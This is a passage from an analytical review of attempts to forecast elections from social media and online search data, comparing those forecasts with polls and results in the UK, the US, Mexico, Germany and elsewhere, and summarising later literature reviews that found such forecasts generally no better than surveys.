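| Burnap and colleagues | 9 March | 29.3 | 28.3 | 4.4 | 23.8 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| MacDonald and Mao, first | 26 March | 32.0 | 34.7 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
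| MacDonald and Mao, second | 1 May | 34.4 | 32.2 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| MacDonald and Mao, third | 5 May | 35.2 | 31.5 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Official result | | 36.8 | 30.4 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 3.8 | |

The Twitter forecast was slightly more accurate than using the 2010 result as the forecast, but only because the Liberal Democrats had lost two thirds of their support since then. It gave UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union, almost twice its actual share. The age of the Twitter data does not explain the error, since MacDonald and Mao's first forecast used data only 17 days newer and had half the error.

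Burnap and colleagues also forecast 9 seats for the Scottish National Party, which won 56. Their forecast of its vote share, however, was too high, at 9.2% compared with an actual 4.7%. The seat forecast was too low because they spread the party's gains evenly across Britain. The party stands only in Scotland, where fewer than a tenth of voters live, so a national rise of 3 points was a rise of 30 points there. They recognised before the vote that their seat forecast for the party was far too low, and attributed this to not knowing where the tweets came from.

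MacDonald and Mao did much better, and seem to have beaten the polls. The final polls had the Conservatives and Labour about level at 34%. Their second forecast put the Conservatives 2.2 points ahead, and their third put them 3.7 points ahead. The Conservatives won by 6.4 points. However, MacDonald and Mao do not mention publishing the third forecast, the closest of the three, before the vote.

It is also doubtful that searches and page views improved the forecast. The final model tested the effect of 12 online topics on five parties, 60 possible effects in all, and found two that were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three on average. The model mostly captured momentum in the polls and movement between parties, which a forecaster could have estimated without Google or Wikipedia. Running the model again with only the polls would show whether the online data added anything.

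The intervals were too narrow as well. In the second forecast, the 95% intervals contained the actual vote share for only three of the five parties. In the third, the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats each finished one seat outside their intervals.

MacDonald and Mao had used a similar method for the Scottish independence referendum of September 2014. Using polls and Google searches up to five days before the vote, they projected 45.0% for independence, and the result was 44.7%. This fell just outside their 90% range of 44.8 to 45.2%. A poll would need a perfectly random sample of about 170,000 voters to give a range that narrow. For the same referendum, a Canadian company that relied mainly on Twitter predicted that independence would win by 8 points, but it lost by more than 10.

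### Forecasts since 2024

Cerina's poll of X users, published before the 2024 US presidential election, is the most informative recent comparison with conventional polls. It interviewed no one, yet its error on the national lead was about 3 points, similar to that of the conventional polls. But both errors favoured Harris, so averaging the two would not have improved on the conventional polls.

*Social Media for Predicting the Mexican Presidential Election* (2024), published in December, six months after the vote, concludes that adding data from Instagram and YouTube could turn failed predictions into successful ones. Choosing a platform because it improves a forecast after the outcome is known is the same kind of choice that made the German tweet counts look good. The conclusion would be more convincing if researchers committed now to using the same platforms and model to forecast Mexico's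 next presidential election.

*Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) is also retrospective. It finds that patterns of retweeting in US states matched the results of the 2020 presidential election, and presents them as a complementary signal. Only five states had changed sides since 2016, so a useful test would be whether retweets could have identified those five.

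Forecasters can easily prove that a forecast came before the vote by posting it to a public archive. *Matching-LLM* (2024) describes forecasts that simulate voters with a language model and do not use online behaviour. The researchers archived their US forecast on 3 November 2024, two days before the election, and their German forecast on 11 February 2025, twelve days before that vote. The archive keeps each version with its date. Anyone forecasting from likes or searches could do the same for free.

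### What the reviews found

Skoric and colleagues (2020) analysed 74 studies that used social media to predict elections or public opinion. Accuracy varied widely, and on average the predictions were less accurate than surveys. Many of the studies were retrospective, so forecasts made in advance would probably do worse.

Brito, Silva Filho and Adeodato (2023), in *Stop trying to predict elections only with twitter*, examined nine earlier reviews, which almost unanimously concluded that such predictions were no better than chance. Brito and colleagues compare Twitter forecasts with the unscientific straw polls that newspapers and magazines ran before 1936. That year, the American magazine *Literary Digest* predicted the wrong president after drawing names from telephone directories and car registrations, which under-represented poorer voters. Brito and colleagues recommend using several platforms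 together with polls and economic data, training models to predict vote shares directly, and developing procedures that other researchers can repeat. Brito and Adeodato had already built such models, so they are not neutral, but their criticism of Twitter agrees with that of researchers with no such model to defend.

Maruyama and Digiampietri found no sign in their 80 studies from 2020 to 2025 that social media had overtaken surveys. Their table of studies shows how rarely researchers test a combination with polls. Only 11 of the 80 list both online data and opinion polls among their sources. The 11 studies measured success in different ways:

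| Main measure of accuracy | Studies combining online data and polls |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 5 |
| Mean squared error | 1 |
| Total absolute error, with intervals | 1 |
| Percentage of correct predictions and similar scores | 3 |
| Description only, without a numerical score | 1 |

Seven of the 11 studies covered a single election. The exceptions include the study of Google searches in four German elections and one by Chin and Wang, which combined Facebook data, polls and prediction markets for Taiwan's 2018 local elections. The study without a numerical score covered Mexico in 2024.

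Of the 80 studies, 21 compared some of their predictions with the election results only in words or charts. Others report an "accuracy" that can be misleading. Maruyama and Digiampietri give the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of 92.9% of tweets correctly. That figure measures how well the model classifies tweets, so the model could still predict the wrong winner.

The review included retrospective studies but does not count how many forecasts came out before the vote. That count would be more useful than another average error, because it would separate forecasts that could have failed publicly from those that researchers could adjust after seeing the result.

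### How much the failures rule out

Supporters of online data can argue that these failures discredit only crude methods. In Maruyama and Digiampietri's review, Twitter accounts for 53 of the 66 uses of social media platforms. Much of the earlier work counted tweets or looked up their words in a list of positive and negative terms. The bad record of tweet counts is weak evidence of how well likes per post, or a model that combines several platforms with polls, would perform. In a revised version of his review, Gayo-Avello (2013) softened his conclusion, saw "some reasons for optimism" and called for closer integration with traditional forecasting.

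Huberty (2015) writes in *Can we vote with our tweet?* that every known method based on social media had failed when researchers used it for genuine forecasts. He blames the data, because the users are not a stable or representative sample of voters and the data contain too little information to correct for this. His own model was far more sophisticated than a tweet count but still did worse than assuming that incumbents would win.

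Huberty's argument is strongest against forecasts that use social media alone. A forecast that uses online data only to track changes between polls doesn't need a representative sample of users, but the relation between clicks and votes must stay stable. In Huberty's data, the relation between words and votes changed within two years.

Researchers have tested combined forecasts too rarely to dismiss them, but no online measure has yet improved on polls consistently from one election to the next. In Germany's 2017 election, for example, Google searches weighted by polls usually came closer to the result than the latest poll did, but in 2021 they seldom did.
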